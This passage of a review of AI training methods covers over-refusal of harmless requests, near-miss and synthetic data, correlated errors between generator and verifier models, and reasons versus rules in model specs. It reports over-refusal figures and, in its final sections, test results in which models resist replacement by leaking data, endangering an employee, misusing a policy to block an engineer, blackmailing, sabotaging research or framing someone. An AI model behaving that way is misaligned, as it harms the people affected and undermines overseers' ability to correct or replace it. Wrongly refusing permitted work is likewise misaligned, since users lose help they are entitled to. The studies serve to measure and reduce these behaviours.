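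The fall in wrong refusals is more certain than the fall in right ones. The main comparison used a single random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. When López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three other training runs with a second seed, wrong refusals on the pairs differed by up to 6.5 points and right refusals by up to 3.1. The fall of almost 29 points in wrong refusals is far larger than the difference between seeds, but the fall of about 4 points in right refusals is only slightly larger.

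Two further comparisons make it less likely that the drop in right refusals was due to chance. In another version of the data, the pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's right refusals from 90.6% to 87.8%. For a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, right refusals fell from 85.3% to 81.0% and wrong refusals from 82.0% to 28.7%. That model's pair accuracy rose from 3–18% to 52–71%, so it still made many errors.

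The high scores on new pairs don't establish what Qwen3-8B learned. In both of the pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the permitted half is a question beginning with "What", while the forbidden half tells the assistant to "Advocate" or "Write" something. If most pairs are like this, a model could score well by answering questions and refusing instructions to write. A tester could check for this by telling the model to write a neutral summary of the refugee policy, and by phrasing a request for propaganda as a question.

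The test also shares the training data's other weaknesses. WildGuard filtered the training answers and scored the results, and the researchers hadn't fully checked for near-duplicates between the training and test requests. One of the published examples of a permitted question asks about the aftermath of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened. A good answer would correct the mistake, and a careless judge might count the correction as a refusal.

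People may also disagree about the rule. Arguing that a border agency behaved maliciously could be propaganda or ordinary political criticism. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the boundary as a choice for whoever deploys the assistant, so their scores measure agreement with one possible choice.

The pairs improved only the part of the boundary they covered. In its second comparison, Qwen3-8B refused 13.2% of XSTest's safe prompts both with and without the pairs. Learning to answer factual questions about refugee policy evidently didn't help it with harmless uses of words like "kill".

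López-Ávila and colleagues made 11,955 harmless requests with dangerous-looking wording, such as "shoot" in competitive games and "liquidate assets" in venture capital. Adding these to training data that contained only refusals sharply reduced wrong refusals on XSTest. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses separate data to address false alarms near a policy's boundary and false alarms on ordinary traffic. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a third kind, in which a safe answer is flagged because of the request before it, and finds that adding more data near the boundary doesn't remove it.

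### Separating the requests inside the model

Near misses can also train a model to represent similar requests differently before it learns to refuse any of them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* calls this contrastive refinement. The method uses 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. Training pulls together the model's hidden states, taken at a middle layer, for prompts from the same group and pushes apart those for prompts from different groups. Ordinary refusal training follows. The aim is that learning to refuse a harmful request will be less likely to affect a harmless one that resembles it.

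The researchers compared this with two simpler methods. One was ordinary refusal training, and the other added the 250 XSTest prompts and suitable answers to that training data.

| Model | Training | XSTest answered | OR-Bench answered | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Near misses added | 75% | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Contrastive refinement | 98% | 83% | 81% |
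| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 66% | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Near misses added | 74% | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive refinement | 93% | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 79% | 59% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | Near misses added | 84% | 59% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | Contrastive refinement | 93% | 85% | 91% |

The XSTest column is weak evidence about new cases, because both methods that used near misses included XSTest prompts in their training data. On OR-Bench, the fairer test, adding near misses to the data clearly helped only Qwen2.5-7B, while contrastive refinement helped all three models.

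Xue and colleagues saw a much larger effect from about the same number of near misses. But their 248 cases made up all the harmless data, and each matched a harmful request in the training set. The 250 XSTest prompts made up about 1% of the data and had no matching harmful requests. Either difference could explain why the XSTest prompts had so little effect.

Contrastive refinement has its own drawbacks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, was 39% after refinement and 45% after ordinary training. A judge model rated the refined model's answers better only 46% of the time.

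Contrastive refinement's advantage also shrank when another group tested it. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* reports results for three chat models trained on 500 examples, 100 of them near misses. Plain fine-tuning on this mixture raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that Llama-2-7B answered from 26% to 66%, and contrastive refinement brought it to 73%. On XSTest, however, refinement did worse than plain fine-tuning for two of the three models. Gemma-7B, for example, answered 72% of safe prompts after refinement and 81% after plain fine-tuning. The researchers were promoting a competing method and may not have found the best settings for refinement, but their results cast doubt on whether it reliably improves on plain fine-tuning with a good share of near misses.

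In their explanation, some over-refusal remains because refusals are all alike while helpful answers vary. Training on harmful requests therefore changes the model in similar directions each time, and the changes add up. They also make the model more likely to refuse near misses, even when every near miss has the right answer in the data.

Their own method, GOAL, removes the part of each near-miss update that lies along these shared refusal directions and makes the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request more distinct. With GOAL, Llama-2-7B answered 77% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and 95% of the safe XSTest prompts. It handled harmful requests about as safely as after plain fine-tuning.

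### Changing how the model refuses

If part of the problem is that refusals are too alike, developers could change the refusals instead of adding cases. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divide a typical refusal into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that follows it. They trained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only how the answers to the harmful requests were worded. The data contained no deliberately constructed near misses.

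| Training answer to harmful requests | Safe XSTest prompts answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe XSTest prompts answered, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39% | 49% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 56% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 83% |

After training with the stock sentence and a reason, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training with only the reason, it explained how to blow up the balloon and still declined to explain how to blow up a house.

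The gain came with a small rise in harmful answers. On two tests of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 2% of the requests in each after training with the stock sentence and reason, and 4% and 5% after training with reasons that named the act. Mistral-7B's rates rose from 1% and 0% to 6% and 8%. On four tests that included adversarial wording, removing the stock sentence made no consistent difference.

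The repetition seems to matter more than the apology. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase isn't a refusal. Replacing the one stock sentence with 15 different refusals gave 55%, higher than with the single sentence but lower than with none. With a fixed opening, the model can easily reduce its training loss by making the same few words more likely after anything that looks dangerous.

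They also tried to tie refusals to particular words. In one version of the data, only answers to harmful requests containing "shoot" began with the stock sentence. The model then answered 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", down from 88%, while its results for most other words barely changed.

The result for "money" was less clear. The share of harmless "money" requests answered fell from 60% to 36% when the stock sentence accompanied that word, but it also fell to 42% when the sentence accompanied any of the other four. With only 50 test requests per word, the difference between 36% and 42% is three requests. The stock sentence can strengthen a surface cue, but it can also affect requests containing other words.

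Developers can combine this remedy with near misses, because it changes the answers to forbidden requests while near misses add permitted requests to the training data. For the employee-location rule, the assistant could decline by explaining that sharing a technician's position might put that person at risk, and the training data could also include customers asking when the technician will arrive.

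A developer who can't retrain the model can use matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests to adjust its instructions. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, measured how strongly a written safety instruction affects a model's internal state just before it answers. They tuned the instruction, or added a tuned ending, to increase this effect on the harmful requests and reduce it on the harmless ones. A single weight sets how much the harmless requests count in the tuning.

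With the original instruction, the small model Gemma 3 1B answered about 14% of harmful requests and refused about 20% of harmless ones. The best tuned version lowered both rates by about 4 points. When the harmless requests had little or no weight, harmful answers fell below 2% and wrong refusals rose above 50%, much as they do when a model trains only on refusals.

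## Biases that enter when a model writes its own examples

Language models wrote most of the near misses described so far, and often the answers and labels as well. This saves a lot of work, but it also puts the models' habits and mistakes into the training data. Four biases matter most for learning a boundary.

| Bias | Example for the employee-location rule | What a classifier may learn |
|---|---|---|
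| Recognisable style | A model writes the leaks, and real transcripts supply the permitted conversations | "Forbid text that reads like the model's" |
| Narrow coverage | Nearly every leak gives the position of a technician's van | "Forbid the coordinates of vans" |
| Missing combinations | The customer is impatient in every leak and patient everywhere else | "Forbid answers to impatient customers" |
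| Shared misreading | The generator and the verifier both treat office coordinates as forbidden | "Forbid all coordinates" |

A shared misreading puts wrong labels into the data. The other three can mislead a classifier even if every label is correct.

### A style that reveals the source

Suppose the firm has 1,000 real transcripts without a leak and only 5 with one, so it has a model write 995 more transcripts with leaks. A classifier that flags any transcript that reads like the model's writing gets 1,995 of the 2,000 labels right. In use, all the conversations are real, so the classifier misses every leak.

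Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, found something similar in document retrieval, where a model has to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones. Training works best with hard negatives, which are documents that look relevant to a query but don't satisfy it. Developers usually mine these by searching a real collection for high-scoring documents that nobody has marked as relevant. Some of these documents are in fact relevant, and the collection may not contain the near misses needed for training. Having a language model write the negatives should avoid both problems.

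The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. The scores below are NDCG@10, which rises towards 100 as relevant documents move up the first ten results.

| Negatives for each query | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random documents | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 |
| 15 mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated only | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
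| 15 mined and 3 generated | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| 15 mined and 3 from CausalNeg | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

Generated negatives alone gave scores near zero. Adding three generated negatives to the mined ones lowered the score on three of the four benchmarks, and the mixture did worse than random documents on NQ and TriviaQA.

The near-zero scores make sense if the model learned to tell real documents from generated ones. When it trained with only generated negatives, every relevant document came from the real collection and every irrelevant one from a language model, so style was enough to separate them. All the test documents came from the real collection, so style couldn't help rank them.

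Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the documents' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their content. About 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained no other kind of document. Queries, relevant documents and mined negatives formed no such clusters of their own. The isolated negatives were more likely to be general background text (88.8%, against 63.8% of the other generated negatives) and to drift off topic. The better generated negatives tended to contain a specific wrong fact, such as the wrong person or date.

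Much of this isolation was due to chance. In three rounds of generation for the same 2,000 queries, 1,085 queries had isolated negatives in at least one round, but only 281 had them in all three.

The researchers also followed the training on mixed negatives. In their loss, a negative d influences training in proportion to its probability

p(d) = exp(s(q, d)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d′)/τ)

where s is the similarity between the query q and a document, τ is a constant, and the sum covers the relevant document and all the negatives. Once the model ranks a negative far below the relevant document, p(d) is close to zero and the negative teaches it almost nothing.

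| Checkpoint | Probability of a generated negative, relative to a mined one | Alignment with the gradient from relevant documents | Gradient size, relative to mined negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | – | – |
| 10 | 1.10 | −0.73 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.25 | −0.53 | 1.22 |
| 80 | 0.005 | −0.24 | 1.42 |

At first, the generated negatives were slightly harder for the model than the mined ones. By checkpoint 80, the model rejected the generated negatives almost completely but still found the mined ones difficult. Early in training, the gradients from generated negatives, which are the directions in which they push the model's weights, strongly opposed those from relevant documents, as one would expect if both were teaching relevance. This opposition later weakened, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the generated negatives had begun to teach the model to detect their source.

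The fall in probability supports that explanation well, but the gradient figures are harder to interpret. A negative with 1/200 of the probability should produce a gradient about 200 times smaller, so the sizes in the last column presumably leave out this weighting. The weaker opposition shows that the gradient's direction changed, but not that the new direction corresponds to source detection. The timing is also uncertain, because the table gives a relative probability of 1.10 at checkpoint 10, while a later comparison in the same paper gives 0.008 by that checkpoint. The benchmark scores are firmer evidence that the generated negatives did harm.

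### Breaking one requirement at a time

CausalNeg, the researchers' remedy, treats relevance as a list of requirements that a document must meet in full. A good negative fails exactly one of them, which makes it a near miss. A language model produces it in three steps:

1. List the requirements that make the relevant document a good answer to the query.
2. Choose one and plan how to break it, by substituting a related entity, shifting to a neighbouring question, or violating a limit such as a date.
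3. Write the negative, preferably by rewriting a real document from the collection and keeping its style.

For a query about events in 2019, for example, the negative might describe the same kind of events in 2017. With this method, the share of generated negatives in isolated clusters fell from 24% to 3%.

CausalNeg also adds a term to the training loss that spreads out the similarity scores of the generated negatives, so that the scores don't bunch around a value that reveals their source. The term also keeps the total probability of the generated negatives near their share of all negatives, 3 in 18. CausalNeg averaged 66.55 over the four benchmarks, compared with 64.65 for mined negatives alone and 63.05 for the simple mixture.

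On TriviaQA, the researchers tested the two parts separately. Using the better negatives without the extra term gave a score of 57.61, and using the extra term with ordinary generated negatives gave 57.11. Either part alone turned a 3.59-point loss against mined negatives into a small gain, and together they gained 2.27 points. Using ten CausalNeg negatives per query instead of three raised the score further, to 60.65.

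Careful writing didn't fully remove the style cue. When the researchers trained only on negatives that broke one requirement, without any mined ones, the model still scored 0.05 on NQ and 0.00 on TriviaQA. They used one small retrieval model and one generator, so the size of the effect may differ with other models.

A guard model avoids the worst of this if the same generator writes both its positive and its negative cases, as in Mazza and Levi's system, because the source doesn't predict the label. The repair firm could have its model write 995 permitted conversations to go with the 995 leaks. But if it also keeps the 1,000 real permitted transcripts in the training set, a classifier can get 2,990 of 2,995 labels right by permitting every real conversation and checking the content only of generated ones. That classifier would miss every real leak. The firm would do better to train on the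 generated conversations and save the real ones for testing.

### More confident on synthetic text

Synthetic data can leave traces even in classifiers that work well. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, tested whether an outsider could tell that a classifier's training data included text from a language model. They fine-tuned small classifiers to judge film reviews, sort news articles and detect spam, using real text, synthetic text or a mixture.

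In the simplest audit by Wu and colleagues, the auditor gives a classifier 200 synthetic texts and averages its confidence in the correct labels. If the average is above a threshold set using 20 reference classifiers, the auditor concludes that the training data included synthetic text. The audit was correct for 86.8% of classifiers on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues report higher confidence on synthetic text even for classifiers whose training data was only 10% synthetic.

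A model asked to write a text for a given label seems to produce an unusually clear example of it, so the classes lie further apart than in real data. The classifiers trained on synthetic text were about as accurate as the others, so this separation isn't in itself evidence of harm. But it matters when a developer chooses how confident a guard model must be before it blocks a message. If generated leaks all score above 95%, then 95% looks like a safe threshold, but a real leak that scores 80% would get through. This is another reason to choose the threshold using real conversations.

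### Narrow coverage

Generating more cases doesn't necessarily produce new kinds of cases. According to *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a generator with no memory of earlier batches keeps producing its most probable outputs. Suppose only one generated leak in 1,000 reveals where a technician lives. A set of 1,000 leaks has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and the firm would need about 3,000 leaks for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

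*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that rare and difficult cases are also where synthetic data is most useful. Raising the generator's temperature setting makes less likely words more frequent. This varies the wording but does little to change which ideas appear, and it can lower the quality of the text.

Listing the kinds of case first works better. If the firm lists 20 kinds of leak and asks for 50 examples of each, it gets 50 leaks about technicians' homes instead of about one. But a list contains only what its writer thought of, so the firm should add kinds that appear in real requests and complaints. It should also try to recover difficult cases that its filters reject, as López-Ávila and colleagues did.

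Using several generators can also help. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that a model's outputs narrowed less when its fine-tuning data came from more varied sources. However, *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) reports that while highly diverse generated data improved the trained model, data that had shifted away from the real distribution made it worse, even when diversity was high. For example, an appliance repair firm would have little use for a thousand varied conversations about spies tracking a technician, because they don't resemble the conversations it has with customers.

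### Missing combinations

Data can contain every feature that matters and still lack some combinations of them. Suppose half of the generated conversations have an impatient customer and half contain a leak. Each feature looks balanced, but the generator may have made the customer impatient whenever it wrote a leak, because pressure makes a leak more believable.

| Customer | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
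| Impatient | 500 | 0 |
| Patient | 0 | 500 |

A classifier can get all these labels right from the customer's tone alone. Feng, Zang and colleagues found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) that guard models can misjudge a combination of features that almost never appears in their training data.

With two features, the firm can request 250 conversations in each cell of the table, but more features are harder to cover. Eight yes-or-no features have 256 combinations, and 1,000 cases spread over them at random would leave about five empty. Twelve features have 4,096 combinations, so at least 3,096 would be empty. Covering every pair of features is more realistic than covering every combination.

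Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a system that fixes the facts and the label before writing the text. Their company, Softplan, designed it to train small models that sort court communications. Code first draws a specification that includes facts such as the type of legal act, the deadline and whether the court granted an injunction. Fixed rules then determine the labels, and the system writes the text to match.

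For the employee-location rule, the code might draw "technician, exact coordinates, customer, patient". The rule gives this combination the label "violation" before a model writes the conversation. If the code draws the customer's tone independently of the other facts, leaks to patient customers will be as common as leaks to impatient ones.

Antunes and colleagues also set out checks on the generated data:

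- They train a simple classifier on surface features, such as length or the presence of a phrase. It must not predict the label better than chance, which they estimate by shuffling the labels. They also plant shortcuts on purpose to make sure that the test can find them.
- Some features are allowed to carry the label because the rule really depends on them. Among cases that share such a feature, the text must still distinguish the labels and the metadata alone must not.
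- Phrases that state a deciding fact, such as a fine, need many wordings, and no single word may always signal the opposite.
- They divide phrases, templates and fictitious organisations between training, validation, selection and testing, with no paraphrases across the four parts.

They also warn that a near miss can change the wrong thing. Changing the subject of a lawsuit, for example, isn't enough to create a court communication that doesn't concern an institution. If the institution is still a party to the case, the communication concerns it by definition, and a negative label would teach the model a contradiction.

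A model trained on this kind of data picked the correct final unit for 37.6% of communications in fictitious organisations it had never seen, compared with 15.2% for a keyword search. The model learned something that transfers, but the experiments include no comparison without the checks, so how much the checks contributed is unknown. Antunes and colleagues acknowledge that the checks remove known shortcuts but can't guarantee realism. A model may also write a conversation that doesn't fit its label, so the firm still needs a verifier.

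### When the generator and the verifier misread the rule

A verifier is little help if it misreads the rule the same way the generator does. For example, the firm might request 500 forbidden and 500 permitted conversations, and the generator and verifier might both wrongly treat an office's coordinates as forbidden, perhaps because employees work there.

| Number and content | Label in the data | Correct label | Verifier |
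|---|---|---|---|
| 400 with technicians' coordinates | Forbidden | Forbidden | Accepts |
| 100 with office coordinates | Forbidden | Permitted | Accepts |
| 480 about prices and arrival times | Permitted | Permitted | Accepts |
| 20 with office coordinates | Permitted | Permitted | Rejects |

The verifier accepts 98% of the conversations, but 100 of the 980 accepted labels are wrong, and the only correctly labelled office conversations are the 20 it rejected. A classifier trained on the accepted conversations will learn to forbid all coordinates. It could score 100% on a test made by the same two models and still get no technician–office pair right.

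Overlapping errors let more wrong labels through even without such a uniform misreading. Suppose the generator mislabels 10% of cases and the verifier misjudges 10%. If their errors are independent, 1.2% of the accepted labels are wrong and the verifier rejects 18% of the cases. If the verifier is wrong about half of the cases that the generator mislabels, 5.6% of the accepted labels are wrong and the verifier rejects only 10% of the cases. The verifier is equally accurate in both situations, but it looks better in the second because it rejects less.

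### How often models make the same mistakes

It is a poor assumption that different language models make errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

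Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When they used one model's answers to grade the others, the scores were too high for models less accurate than that one, especially those from the same company.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. The comparison is rough because the figure for people comes from earlier research, and because any two forecasters make similar errors when an event surprises everyone.

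A firm can't use these numbers directly in the calculation above. With only two labels, two wrong answers always match, so the firm needs to know how often both models are wrong about the same case. It can learn this only by having people label some of its own near misses.

### Judging one's own mistakes

Several studies have found that models favour their own answers when they act as judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful self-preference persisted especially when the judge was bad at the task itself. Such a judge may be unable to tell which answer is better.

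In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often voted for that answer too. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. A real self-preference remained in some tasks. The 2025 paper had also reported that reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias, but with this control, reasoning helped only inconsistently.

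Using a different judge therefore doesn't solve the problem if the same cases are difficult for that judge. However, there is good evidence that models have particular trouble catching errors they would make themselves. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models check answers to questions about medical images. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, they found that the odds of a verifier accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

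Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't fix this. In 79% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. The model evidently didn't need to see its earlier answer or recognise its style to repeat the mistake. A generator that misreads the employee-location rule would probably misread it again as a verifier.

A verifier from another model family is usually a better choice. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 37 models on nine kinds of problem. It defines a verifier's gain as the share of correct answers among those the verifier accepts, minus the share among all answers. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different family. It shrank as the verifier's own answers became more similar to those of the model it was checking.

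A stronger generator makes fewer errors, but those that remain can be harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their wrong answers easy to reject, while stronger generators contradicted themselves less often.

### Giving the verifier a narrower question

The same model can still be a useful verifier if it has something new to work with. Examples in *VeriHarness* (2026) include rival answers to compare, a single claim to check, outside evidence and checklists written by people.

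Jin and colleagues had a model identify the smallest visible difference between the proposed answer and an alternative. A fresh copy of the model then looked for that difference in the image without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned its observation into a verdict. This caught 2,809 of the wrongly accepted answers (23.9%) and overturned 1,064 of the rightly accepted ones (12.1%).

For the employee-location rule, the firm could ask the verifier "Whose position do these coordinates give?" instead of "Does this conversation break the rule?" The verifier would answer "the firm's office" for the 100 mislabelled conversations, and code would then label them as permitted. Whoever writes the code could still misread the rule, but the mistake would be in one line that the rule's author can read, instead of in a hundred labels.

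The author should also read at least one case of each kind. In the example, a random sample of 20 accepted conversations has an 88% chance of including a mislabelled one, but that chance would fall to 18% if only 10 conversations in 1,000 were about offices. A sample with one conversation of each kind would always include one about an office.

### The case for self-generated data

Despite these biases, training a model on its own text has an advantage, because that text stays close to the model's existing distribution. Text that a model would rarely write has a high loss, so training on it can change the model in ways unrelated to the rule. That may be why López-Ávila and colleagues' model refused fewer harmless requests after training on its own answers. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuning on synthetic data reduced models' resistance to attack but preserved the quality of their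 outputs, while human-written data tended to reduce both.

This argument applies to the answers, but not to the requests or the labels. The requests should resemble what customers send, and the labels should follow what the rule's author meant. A model's own distribution is not a reliable guide to either. The repair firm could take requests from its customers, have the author label the difficult ones, and let the assistant write the replies. Someone would still have to check them, because an assistant that already withholds the head office's coordinates would otherwise supply its own refusals as correct answers.

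## Setting a rule's scope with reasons, subrules and examples

Whoever writes a rule can label difficult cases and also spell out more of the rule's boundary in its text. The repair firm could add subrules, a reason or examples to its employee-location rule, then give a model the longer text as instructions or train the model on it.

| Addition | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Subrules | "The rule covers street names and map links. It does not cover offices or arrival times." |
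| A reason | "Someone could use this information to follow or harm a member of staff." |
| Examples | A request for a technician's coordinates with a refusal, and a request for the head office's coordinates with an answer |

The subrules settle whether the assistant may name the street where a technician is working, but they don't cover a photograph of the technician's van outside a well-known café. The reason behind the rule clearly applies to the photograph. But a model that had only the reason might apply it too broadly and refuse to tell customers when to expect their repair, because an arrival time reveals to a stranger when a technician will be at a particular door.

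### Arguments for rules and for reasons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypotheses about what makes a constitution work in unfamiliar situations. The first is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out how to behave where the rule gives no answer, while a model that knows only the rule will struggle. The second is that explicit, comprehensive rules cover more situations, and that values may be too flexible and vague to constrain a model. The paper associates the emphasis on judgment with Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its assistant Claude, and the emphasis on clear rules with OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec.

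OpenAI has since moved towards values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it reorganises the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update removes much of the detailed style guidance but keeps firm safety boundaries and a chain of command for resolving conflicting instructions. OpenAI therefore still relies on rules where it considers mistakes most serious.

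Another argument for explicit rules is that outsiders can check whether an assistant follows them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the need for "a clear public framework" as a reason for having the document. A reader can more easily tell whether an assistant has broken a rule against giving out coordinates than whether it has shown too little care.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The repair price in the employee-location example has the same weakness, because almost any reading of the rule gives the right answer there.

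Legal theorists have long debated whether principles or cases should guide a judge. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares Ronald Dworkin's account, which emphasises the principles behind the law, with Cass Sunstein's, which emphasises analogies between cases. He connects Dworkin's account with constitutional training and Sunstein's with methods in which models reason from earlier cases. In practice, judges usually decide on particular facts and explain why, and later judges use both the facts and the reasons. Developers can likewise attach reasons to their training cases.

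### One set of examples with two reasons

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether stated reasons can change what a model learns from identical examples. Their method, model spec midtraining, adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on generated documents that discuss its spec. They first tested it on preferences about cheese:

1. They wrote two specs that contained the same cheese preferences but gave different reasons for them. In one, the preferred cheeses were affordable and accessible, and in the other, they were associated with American culture.
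2. They trained two copies of a base model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents about one spec each.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.
4. They asked the models about subjects that the conversations hadn't covered.

The first model consistently preferred cheaper items in subjects such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, and the cheese conversations fit both values, so the documents determined which value each model learned.

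To check whether the documents alone had taught the models to like cheap or American things, Li and colleagues also tested models trained on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese conversations. These models showed the values less strongly in the new subjects, so the conversations contributed to the effect.

The firm could see something similar. Suppose it trained an assistant to withhold technicians' coordinates. If it explained that strangers might harm the technicians, the assistant might also withhold their home telephone numbers. If it used the same training examples but explained that competitors might learn how the firm organises its work, the assistant might instead withhold the number of vans on the road.

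The cheese experiment shows how far a preference can spread, but not whether a model learns where to stop applying it. Neither spec's test, for example, included a case where the affordable option was a bad choice.

### Reasons compared with subrules

Li and colleagues then tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and could prevent this by leaking information or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data contained only simple conversations with one question and one answer.

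Training on both the documents and the conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on conversations that included the assistant's written reasoning reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

One experiment compared reasons with subrules using three specs based on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added explanations of the values and motivations behind them, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. Both the explanations and the subrules lowered the overall rate of harmful actions.

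The researchers also checked the models' reasoning for what they call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety policy to justify a harmful action. For example, an agent with a rule about protecting company data might use that rule to justify blocking an engineer who plans to replace the agent.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
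| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse is partly an error about scope, because the model applies a rule to a situation its author never meant it to cover. It makes sense that reasons would help, since someone who knows that the data rule exists to protect customers can see that it doesn't give an agent the right to keep its job.

The specs with reasons and with subrules were the same length, and all three specs produced the same amount of training data, so the advantage of reasons over subrules wasn't due to more text. But for Qwen3-32B, that advantage was only two percentage points. The reasons may also have worked partly by giving the models grounds for following the rules at all. A model could then misuse a rule less often without understanding its boundary any better.

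Training on documents may also help less as developers add more fine-tuning data. With 41 million tokens of documents, the Qwen models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a similar rate of harmful actions. But with up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B approached zero harmful actions even without the documents. Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the test can't distinguish the methods once both have rates near zero.

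### Right actions with and without explanations

Reasons can also appear in the training answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional tests. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, then selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the harmful option. Training on these transcripts reduced the average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%.

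They then generated new answers by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about its uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. The new answers still avoided the harmful option, but also tended to discuss the ethical reasons for avoiding it.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
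| None added | – | 22% |
| Right actions in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Right actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant explained what it thought the user should do. These conversations were much less like the tests, because the assistant faced no dilemma itself and had no tools. Training on them still worked as well as training on about 28 times as much data that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader, older assessment of misaligned behaviour.

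Models learned more narrowly from the scenarios that resembled the tests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like these, and it then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from explanations. The most effective extra instructions also told the assistant to oppose deception strongly and to leave final decisions to humans, so the new answers may have differed in what they recommended as well as in how fully they explained it. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, so the number of transcripts does not explain the improvement.

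In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. The misconduct rate was 19% without this step but only 2% without a similar step that improved the users' questions, which is within the margin of error of the full method. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on improving the answers first.

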